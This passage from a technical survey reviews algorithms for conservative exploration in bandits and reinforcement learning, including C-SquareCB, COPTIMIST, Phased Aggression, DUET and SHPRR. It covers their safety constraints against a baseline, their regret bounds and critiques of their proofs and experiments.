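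Even the √n is doubtful, because the proof adds up the per-round bounds as if they were independent errors that cancel, but regret is never negative and can't cancel. The step also assumes that the features of the chosen actions are independent Gaussian draws, which Lin and Moothedath themselves call restrictive after the first stage. They report that in experiments on artificial data and film ratings, the algorithm always met the constraint and did better than three alternatives. However, the noise in the artificial data had a standard deviation of only 0.001, which makes it easy to get accurate estimates from a short first stage.

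### Any reward function that a regression method can learn

Confidence sets are hard to construct when rewards aren't linear. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) showed how to do without them. Its method needs only an online regression algorithm, which predicts each outcome before seeing it and then updates its model. After n rounds, the algorithm's total squared error may exceed that of the best function in a chosen class by at most Reg(n).

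*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) adds a safety test to this method. It uses costs instead of rewards and limits the learner's total cost to 1 + α times the baseline's, so the allowed loss κ is α times the baseline's cost. This can be much stricter than allowing the same fraction of the baseline's reward. For a baseline that succeeds 90% of the time, α = 0.1 allows a loss of 0.01 per round instead of 0.09.

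Their algorithm, C-SquareCB, works as follows in each round:

1. The regression method predicts a cost ŷ for each of the K actions.
2. Each action other than the one with the lowest prediction gets a probability of 1/(K + γ · gap), where the gap is the difference between its prediction and the lowest one. The best-looking action gets the rest.
3. The learner draws a candidate from these probabilities.
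4. It adds up the predicted costs of all exploratory rounds, the known costs of the fallback rounds and a margin for prediction errors. If the total is within the limit, it plays the candidate, and otherwise the baseline.

When γ = 100 and the five actions have predicted costs of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the learner chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost with probability 81%, the next with 7% and each of the others with 4%. The learner explores less as γ grows during the run.

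The margin in step 4 doesn't depend on how accurate any single prediction is. If the squared errors of m predictions add up to R, the errors themselves add up to at most √(mR). For example, 10,000 predictions with a total squared error of 25 can be off by at most 500 altogether. Reg(n) limits the squared error, and Deb and colleagues use the margin

16√(m(Reg(m) + log(4/δ))).

As printed, m counts only earlier exploratory rounds, so the first exploratory round has no margin. If the regression method's first prediction is too low, the learner can break the constraint in round one. Including the candidate round in m would fix this.

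The factor of 16 makes the test very cautious. Even if Reg(m) is only 1, the margin at δ = 0.001 is about 49√m, or 0.49 per round after 10,000 exploratory rounds. With κ = 0.05 and Δ_0 = 0.1, a learner that always chose the best action would need about 106,000 exploratory rounds to exceed this margin.

Up to terms in log(1/δ), the regret is of order

√(Kn · Reg(n)) + K · Reg(n)/(κ(κ + Δ_0)).

The budget argument gives this result with ξ² = K · Reg(n). To get it, Deb and colleagues had to change how Foster and Rakhlin choose γ. A constant γ suited to the whole run keeps regret low at the end but can allow large losses early on, when the learner has no budget to cover them. So Deb and colleagues increase γ with the number of exploratory rounds.

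A second algorithm, C-FastCB, measures prediction errors with a logarithmic loss. The main term of its regret grows with √L* instead of √n, where L* is the total cost of the best policy. If the best policy has a cost of 0.01 per round, L* is 50 after 5,000 rounds. But the right choice of γ depends on L*, which the learner doesn't know.

### Neural networks in the safety test

Deb and colleagues prove that Reg(n) grows only like log n when the regression method is a neural network. The safety guarantee and the regret bound then both hold for the neural network, and the extra regret is of order K log n/(κ(κ + Δ_0)). The proof requires a very wide network whose weights stay close to their random starting values, and contexts that are sufficiently different from one another. Their experiments used a different network from the one in the theorem.

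| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Smooth | ReLU, which has a kink at zero |
| Width | Large, depending on how distinct the contexts are | 100 |
| Prediction | Average over about log n randomly perturbed copies | One unperturbed network |
| Exploration parameter γ | Set by a formula | Tuned by search |

Deb and colleagues turned six public classification datasets into bandit problems in which a correct label has a loss of 0.01 and a wrong one has a loss of 1. Over 5,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than a conservative linear learner. Both also kept to the constraint, which the researchers checked by comparing them with versions that had no safety test.

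The constraint was fairly easy to meet because the baseline always chose the same label. If all labels are equally common, guessing at random does as well on average as such a baseline, so even purely random exploration would meet the constraint. It would be much harder to meet with a baseline that was right 90% of the time.

The safety guarantee doesn't have to depend on the network. Deb and colleagues mention that the learner could count the costs it has incurred, as Garcelon and colleagues count received rewards, but they reject this because they say it gives no control over the number of fallbacks. The budget argument suggests that the number would still be controlled, because the argument only requires the regret of the exploratory rounds to be at most about ξ√m, and the noise in the observed costs adds another term of order √m. A learner that also assumed the highest possible cost for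 its next action would be safe with any network, and a poor network would only cause more fallbacks.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling often works better in practice than optimistic methods. In a linear bandit, it draws a random θ from a normal distribution around the current estimate and plays the action that is best for that θ. *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) combines Thompson sampling with a safety test in the algorithm LinCCB-TS.

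A random draw isn't a lower bound, so the test has to allow for two errors: the distance between the draw and the estimate, and the distance between the estimate and the truth. This makes it more demanding than CLUCB's test. The proof limits the number of fallbacks to order

d² · min{d, log K} · log² n/(κ(κ + Δ_0)),

which is larger than CLUCB's by a factor of min{d, log K} and also grows slowly with n. The ordinary part of the regret, of order d√n · min{√d, √(log K)} up to logarithms, has a similar extra factor, which Thompson sampling has even without a constraint.

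The test also estimates each past action's value with the θ drawn in that round and never updates the estimate. Cheng's experiment suggests that this can cause many unnecessary fallbacks. C-SquareCB also keeps its old predictions, but its proof relies on them because Reg(n) applies only to predictions made before the outcome is observed.

The algorithm as printed draws θ with a covariance matrix that grows with the data, so the draws would become more erratic as the learner gained experience. The covariance should be the inverse of that matrix, as in the proof. The paper's main text has no experiments, so it leaves open whether Thompson sampling keeps its practical advantage under the stricter test.

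### Reweighting old episodes

CUCRL2 estimates every transition probability, which is impossible in an MDP with continuous states. Daoudi and colleagues instead estimate a new policy's value directly from episodes that other policies produced.

They use importance sampling. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce a recorded episode, that episode's return counts double. The learner can calculate this ratio by multiplying the ratios of the action probabilities over all the steps. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because they are the same under both policies and cancel.

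That product can become enormous. If the new policy takes each recorded action with probability 0.6 and the old one with probability 0.5, the weight is about 6 after ten steps and more than 10²³ after 300. Daoudi and colleagues keep the weights under control in three ways:

- They compare the new policy with the average of all the policies played so far. An episode then gets a large weight only if none of the past policies was likely to produce it.
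- They cap the weights at a level that rises with the number of episodes. When returns are never negative, the cap can only lower the estimate on average, which is the safe direction.
- They can choose a distribution over policy parameters instead of a single policy. The learner draws parameters once per episode, so the weight is a single ratio and doesn't grow with the number of steps.

After k episodes, the estimate's error is at most of order k^(−ε/(1+ε)), where ε is between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the policies overlap. In the best case, ε = 1, the bound is the usual 1/√k.

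The resulting algorithm, COPTIMIST, picks the policy with the highest upper bound. It plays that policy if the lower bounds of all policies so far, including the new one, add up to at least the required minimum, and otherwise plays the baseline. For ε = 1 its regret is of order

√n + Δ_0/(κ(κ + Δ_0)),

up to logarithms and a factor that grows as the policies overlap less. Every policy the learner might consider must overlap with whatever it has played before. A deterministic baseline violates this condition, because its episodes contain no information about other actions.

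The printed test also uses a lower bound for the baseline's own episodes, although the algorithm assumes that V_b is known. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, V_b = 0.5, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. After 10,000 episodes of the baseline alone, the margin is still about 0.059 per episode, which is more than κ = 0.05, so the learner can't explore yet. Crediting these episodes with V_b would avoid the wait.

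On a small gridworld with α = 0.1, neither COPTIMIST nor the conservative version of UCBVI violated the constraint, and conservative UCBVI had lower regret. COPTIMIST also learned MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In episodes of 300 steps, it never violated the constraint and did almost as well as its unconstrained counterpart, which violated it for a while. But α was 0.5, so the learner could lose half of the baseline's return without violating the constraint. Daoudi and colleagues also capped the error margins at 20 because the theoretical ones made the learner too cautious, and the guarantee doesn't cover capped margins.

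### Deep reinforcement learning

COPTIMIST is impractical for large problems because it must search the whole policy space in every episode. Daoudi and colleagues therefore keep its structure and replace each part with a method that works with deep networks.

Any standard algorithm can propose the next policy. Fitted Q-evaluation then evaluates it by training a network to predict the return that follows each state and action. The target for each recorded step is the reward plus the network's prediction for the next state if the new policy acts from there on. This method avoids the long products of ratios.

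The lower bound comes from repeating the evaluation on different samples of the data. One version, bootstrapping, resamples the data many times and uses the spread of the results as a confidence interval. Theory supports such intervals only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and under conditions that deep networks may not meet. The other version trains several networks and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average prediction. This has no guarantee, because all the networks can make the same mistake. Since such networks tend to overestimate returns, Daoudi and colleagues also run the test with a smaller α than the one they want to enforce.

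One experiment tested bootstrapping on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. The baseline was a half-trained version of the learner. Over three runs, the unconstrained learner fell far below the required return early on, while the conservative one stayed close to the baseline at first and still reached the maximum reward.

The experiments on two simulated robots, Cheetah and Hopper, used five networks and α = 0.2. The learner met the constraint "most of the time", and complied fully only with the smaller α in the test. It also learned faster than the unconstrained version, probably because the half-trained baseline supplied useful data. There were three runs per task and the multipliers were chosen separately for each robot, so the results are little evidence of how often such a learner would violate the constraint on a new problem.

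All of these experiments used simulators or recorded data. In a simulator, researchers can run every policy many times to check whether it met the constraint, but a company with a live system can observe each policy for only a few episodes.

In a problem that restarts, the learner could also use the returns it has received. Each episode's return is an unbiased measurement of the policy that produced it, so the learner can check its past performance without a network. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the total over 10,000 exploratory episodes is at most about 152 above its expectation with 99% probability, by a standard inequality for bounded variables. At V_b = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the constraint permits a loss of 500 over those episodes, while COPTIMIST's margins would total about 590 even in the most favourable case. Only the next policy's value is unknown, and the learner can assume it is zero.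 This test would require knowing V_b, and its margin would have to be slightly larger for the bound to hold at all times, but its safety wouldn't depend on the network.

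## Limiting the loss to a fixed amount instead of a fraction

At α = 0.1 and V_b = 0.5, the conservative constraint lets Zonlex fall 500 behind its current page after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 behind after a million. Additive protection instead caps the total loss against the baseline at a fixed amount, or at an amount that grows only as log n.

A fixed cap is looser than the fractional limit at first but much stricter over a long run. With a cap of 5, the learner can try a new page in round one, whereas under the fractional constraint it must first build up an allowance, which doesn't reach 5 until round 100. If the baseline is already the best policy, an unconstrained learner's loss against it keeps growing like √n, which eventually exceeds any fixed cap but is far below the κn that the fractional constraint allows.

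Unlike the fractional allowance, an additive cap doesn't depend on where the reward scale has its zero.

### When the learner sees every outcome

An investor can check afterwards how every stock did, including the ones they didn't buy. Researchers call this full information, and a learner that has it gives up little by capping its loss at a fixed amount. In *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) studied a learner that divides a stake among several options in each round. Each option returns between 0 and 1 per unit staked, and the learner then sees all the returns. The baseline is any fixed division of the stake, such as equal shares.

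Standard algorithms don't protect this baseline. Suppose two options alternate, with one returning 1 while the other returns 0, so that equal shares earn 0.5 in every round. A standard algorithm moves some of the stake to the option that just returned 1, right before the other one does. If it moves 1/√n of the stake each time, then over n = 10,000 rounds it loses 0.01 relative to equal shares in every second round, or 50 in total.

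Moving the stake more slowly reduces this loss, but the learner takes longer to follow an option that really is better. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of standard algorithms, the product of the worst-case regret to the best option and the worst-case regret to equal shares is at least of order n.

Their own algorithm, Phased Aggression, escapes this trade-off by mixing a standard learner with the baseline. Let R be the most that the learner on its own can fall behind the best option. With five options and 10,000 rounds, R is about √(10,000 × ln 5), or roughly 128. The algorithm has two rules:

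1. Start with a weight of 1/R on the learner and the rest on the baseline.
2. When the baseline has fallen more than 2R behind the best option since the last restart, double the learner's weight and restart the learner from scratch.

While the learner has weight w, it can fall at most R behind the baseline, so the mixture loses at most wR. When a phase ends, the baseline is more than 2R behind the best option, and the learner is at most R behind that option. The learner is therefore at least R ahead of the baseline, and the mixture has gained at least wR.

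| Phase | Learner's weight | Most the mixture can lose in this phase | Least it gained in earlier phases | Largest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/128 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/32 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 128 | 127 | 1 |

The total loss against the baseline never exceeds 1, however long the run. But regret to the best option rises from R to order R log R, because the learner may have to start over in each of about log R phases. Some increase is unavoidable, since Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret to the best option is of order √n must, in the worst case, also fall behind equal shares by order √n.

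Phased Aggression requires R to be set in advance, which requires knowing the length of the run. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* removes this requirement with the algorithm COMPASS-Hedge, which starts with a small R and raises it when the learner's measured regret exceeds it. The loss against the baseline grows like log² n. Regret to the best option is of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, even when an opponent chooses the losses, as long as the opponent reacts only mildly to the learner's actions. If the losses are random and one option is best by a margin Δ, regret is of order log² n/Δ.

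In a test on daily returns from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to both NVIDIA, the best stock of the period, and SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500. These results are hard to reconcile, because a learner that kept up with NVIDIA should have far outperformed SPY unless converting returns into bounded losses removed most of the difference.

### Why a fixed cap is expensive in a bandit

In a bandit, the learner may lose reward while gathering information. Suppose an alternative page is either ε better or ε worse than the default. Finding out which takes about 1/ε² pulls, and if the page is worse, the learner loses about 1/ε in total over those pulls. A learner that may lose at most B against the default can therefore detect only differences larger than about 1/B. If the page is better by slightly less than that, the learner never detects the improvement and misses a gain of about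 n/B over n rounds.

Several alternatives have to share the same B, so each gets fewer pulls. This is why Lattimore's trade-off, mentioned earlier, depends on K, the number of arms including the default. A regret of B to one arm forces a regret of order nK/B to another. With n = 10,000 and K = 4, a balanced learner has a regret of about 200 to every arm. Lowering the regret to the default arm to 20 raises the regret to some other arm to about 2,000. Lowering it to 1 gives a bound of 40,000, which isn't useful because a learner can't lose more than 10,000 in that time if the means differ by at most 1. These figures are orders of magnitude, because the theorem holds only up to constant factors.

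Lattimore's simulations show the same pattern. With two arms and 5,000 rounds, he set a regret target of about 17 for the favoured arm and 292 for the other. The algorithm did much better than a balanced one when the favoured arm was the best, and much worse otherwise.

The fractional constraint adds little regret because the loss it allows grows with time. Setting B = κn in Lattimore's formula gives K/κ, the penalty that Wu and colleagues proved for the conservative constraint. At α = 0.1, the allowed loss B is 500 after 10,000 rounds, and the regret relative to the other arms is only about 80.

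A cap that grows like log n is still too strict, because it can force the nearly linear regret mentioned earlier. Hu and colleagues use an example with two options and a baseline that always plays the first. In this example, a cap B below √n/30 can force a regret of at least n/(330B). With B = log n, this lower bound grows almost in proportion to n, from about 220 after a million rounds to 146,000 after a billion.

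### Baselines that already explore

Lattimore's result applies when the baseline is a single arm. *Best of Both Worlds* avoids it by requiring the baseline to have coverage. The motivation comes from games such as rock-paper-scissors, where playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. A standard learner would exploit that opponent but could lose order √n against a strong one. The balanced strategy has coverage, so a player can use it as the baseline, risk an expected loss of at most 1, and still learn to beat a weak opponent.

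The algorithm is Phased Aggression with estimates in place of the outcomes the learner can't see. Suppose the mixture shows a page with probability 0.05. If a visitor sees the page and clicks, the learner counts 20 clicks for it, and in all other rounds it counts none. On average this gives the page's true click rate. The estimates would vary wildly if the probability could approach zero, but as long as the baseline keeps at least half the weight, every option's probability is at least δ/2.

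Playing the baseline now provides data on every option without any loss relative to the baseline, because its value V_b already includes the trials. But a company still gives up some return if it adopts such a baseline just to get coverage. Zonlex's current page earns 0.5, while the earlier mixture, which shows each of the four alternatives to 5% of visitors, earns 0.49. If Zonlex switched to that mixture, it would fall 100 behind its current page over 10,000 rounds. The cap wouldn't limit this loss, because it applies only to losses relative to the mixture.

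The protection makes the learner slow. For this baseline and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm sets R to about 3,590 and gives the learner an initial weight of 1/3,590. It doubles that weight only after the baseline has fallen about 7,200 behind the best page, which takes some 65,000 rounds at 0.11 per round, so the learner hardly departs from the baseline throughout the run. A longer run also raises R, which grows like √n, so the weight first doubles only in runs of more than about 425,000 rounds.

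Some dependence on δ is unavoidable. *Best of Both Worlds* proves that the regret must be at least of order √(n/δ) for some baselines, while its algorithm achieves regret of order √n/δ. At δ = 0.05, coverage contributes a factor of about 4.5 to the lower bound and 20 to the upper bound.

If a baseline never uses some options, the learner can run the algorithm on only the options the baseline does use. Its loss against the baseline is still at most a constant, but it then competes only with the best strategy restricted to those options.

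### DUET: two tests instead of a known horizon

DUET, the algorithm of Hu and colleagues, combines coverage with a threshold R that it adjusts during the run. In the simplest case, where each action is a single arm with a loss between 0 and 1, it starts with R = 2 and gives the learner and the baseline equal weight. After every round, it estimates how far each of them has fallen behind the best fixed action since the last restart, and applies two tests in order:

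1. If the learner is more than R behind, DUET doubles R, resets the learner's weight to 1/R and restarts the learner.
2. Otherwise, if the baseline is more than 4R behind and the learner doesn't yet have full weight, DUET doubles the learner's weight and restarts it.

The first test makes DUET more cautious, and the second makes it bolder. When the second test ends a phase, the learner is more than 3R ahead of the baseline, so with weight w the mixture has gained more than 3wR. The learner never ends a phase more than 2R behind, so the mixture loses at most 2wR in the current phase. For R = 8, the gains and losses are as follows.

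| Learner's weight | Most the mixture can lose in this phase | Least it gained in earlier phases at R = 8 | Largest total loss at R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 9 | none (at least 1 ahead) |
| 1 | 16 | 21 | none (at least 5 ahead) |

The loss against the baseline is therefore at most 2 for each value of R. Since R doubles each time it changes, it takes about log n values during a run, and the total loss is at most of order log n. These sums use estimated losses, but the estimates are correct on average, so the same limit holds for the expected loss.

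For the Zonlex mixture with 5% on each alternative, the theorem limits the expected loss to 44 after 10,000 rounds and 58 after a million. A fractional constraint with α = 0.01 would allow losses of 49 and 4,900. The theorem's bound has no large or unspecified constant, unlike the other bounds on DUET's performance.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if an opponent chooses the losses, regret to the best action is of order √(n/δ), times the cube of a logarithm. For ordinary bandits, this matches the lower bound in *Best of Both Worlds* up to logarithms, so DUET's regret also depends on coverage in a better way than the earlier algorithm's. DUET doesn't need to be told whether the losses are random or chosen by an opponent. It raises R only after the learner's estimated regret exceeds R, so R stays small when the problem is easy.

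Proving this was difficult because a phase can end by chance. If an action happens to look good for a while, the learner's regret seems larger, which can trigger the first test. Ordinary regret bounds hold at times chosen in advance, so Hu and colleagues had to derive bounds for phases whose end depends on the data.

The logarithms make the bound for random losses very weak in practice. In the Zonlex example, even with the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls below the regret of always playing the baseline only after about three billion rounds. The paper's main text reports no experiments, so it is unclear how much sooner DUET would start to outperform the baseline. The implementation also has to list every action, which is impossible when there are very many routes through a network.

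DUET also gives a weaker kind of guarantee than Conservative UCB. Conservative UCB satisfies its constraint at all times with high probability, whereas DUET limits only the expected loss at any time fixed in advance, so a single run may lose much more than that limit.

### Conservative bandits with an adversary

Wu and colleagues also consider a fractional constraint when an adversary chooses the rewards. The default arm gives a reward of V_b in every round, and the adversary sets the other arms' rewards between 0 and 1. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm but can't predict the algorithm's random choices.

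Past averages are of little use for predicting such rewards, so confidence intervals are useless. The learner runs a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits with the same safety test as Du and colleagues, which adds up the rewards received so far and assumes that the next one is zero. The guarantee holds with certainty because, as in their setting, the default arm's reward is fixed.

This adds regret of order K/κ², up to logarithmic factors, compared with K/κ when rewards are random. With four alternatives, that is 1,600 instead of 80 at α = 0.1, and 160,000 instead of 800 at α = 0.01.

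After t rounds, the standard algorithm is at most about ξ√t behind the default arm, while the constraint allows it to be κt behind. Once t exceeds (ξ/κ)², the learner no longer needs to fall back on the default arm. The proof bounds the loss in each earlier round by 1, the largest possible.

This seems wasteful, but part of the higher penalty may be unavoidable. By the budget argument, the learner may need up to ξ²/(4κ²) fallbacks if no alternative beats the default arm while it explores. With random rewards, it needs this many only when Δ_0 is small, so each fallback adds little regret. An adversary who can predict the fallbacks could make them add more regret by giving an alternative high rewards only while the learner plays the default arm.

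Wu and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm, the analysis or the problem itself causes the higher penalty, and no later work appears to have settled the question. Lattimore's algorithm for adversarial rewards, Exp3-γ, puts a large initial weight on the default arm. With a suitable regret target, it satisfies the constraint in expectation at the end of the run, and its regret is of order √(Kn) + K/κ, up to logarithms. So if the higher penalty is unavoidable, it must be because the constraint applies in every round or because it applies to the rewards received.

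### Searching for the best option when the baseline isn't available

Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, study a search that, unlike all these methods, can't fall back on the baseline. For example, Zonlex might run an experiment that shows some visitors only new pages. The learner knows V_b, and each visitor adds V_b minus the reward to its total loss. That total must never exceed a fixed budget B, and the learner can make at most T pulls. At the end it names the arm it considers best, aiming to be right as often as possible.

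A reward above V_b lowers the total loss, so playing good arms allows further trials. But the learner can't lower the loss at will, because it doesn't know in advance which arms are good.

SHPRR builds on sequential halving, a standard search method. In each phase, the learner tries all the remaining arms in turn and then discards the half with the lower averages. The average loss per pull is highest in the early phases, when the bad arms are still included. SHPRR therefore gives each phase a share of the budget proportional to m^a, where m is the number of arms left and a is a setting between 0 and 1. The next table shows the shares for 256 arms and B = 384.

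| Setting | First phase, 256 arms | Last phase, 2 arms |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (equal shares) | 48 | 48 |
| a = 0.5 | 120 | 11 |
| a = 1 | 193 | 1.5 |

A phase ends when it reaches its limit on pulls or when one more pull might take it over its share. Whatever is left, including gains from good arms, carries over to the next phase. The learner therefore stays within B on every run, without relying on estimates.

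A fixed limit on realised losses is practical here only because the search ends. If the search continued forever, even an arm exactly as good as the baseline would eventually exceed any fixed limit by chance, because its total loss relative to the baseline is a random walk.

The guarantee bounds the probability of choosing the wrong arm by

7 · log₂²K · exp(−Γ/(8 · log₂²K)),

where K is the number of arms at the start. To get Γ, Nouli and colleagues take a lower estimate of the number of pulls per arm in each phase, multiply it by the square of a gap between the best arm and one that the phase should eliminate, and use the smallest result. The estimate reflects the falling cost of exploration, because the proof shows that the arms that survive each phase are, on average, closer to the best. But the exponent contains an extra factor of log₂K compared with the bound for the earlier method SH-RR,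 which uses equal shares. For 256 arms that is a factor of 8, and a further logarithm enters through Γ, so the new bound is better only when the savings in later phases are large. It also applies to a version that discards each phase's data before the next, whereas the tested version keeps all of it.

In simulations with B = 384 and at most 50,000 pulls, using the loss budget early helped greatly on a problem called Trap, where SHPRR with a = 0.9 found the best arm in 93% of 500 runs, compared with 53% for SH-RR. Two other search methods found it in 46% and 3% of runs, but they were not designed for a loss budget, and the researchers stopped them when it ran out. In a problem with one good arm and many equally bad ones, one of these two methods succeeded in 99.8% of runs and SHPRR in about 90%. Using the budget early brings no advantage there, because every bad arm adds the same loss per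 pull.

Nouli and colleagues also used votes from three *New Yorker* cartoon caption contests, each with 3,000 to 6,000 captions. With a = 0.5, SHPRR found the funniest caption in 53% of runs in one contest and 72% in another, more often than the other methods. Setting a = 0.9 worked best in the third contest, but in the first two it used too much of its budget too early. The best setting depends on how quickly the bad arms drop out, which is unknown in advance, so Nouli and colleagues recommend 0.5 as the default.
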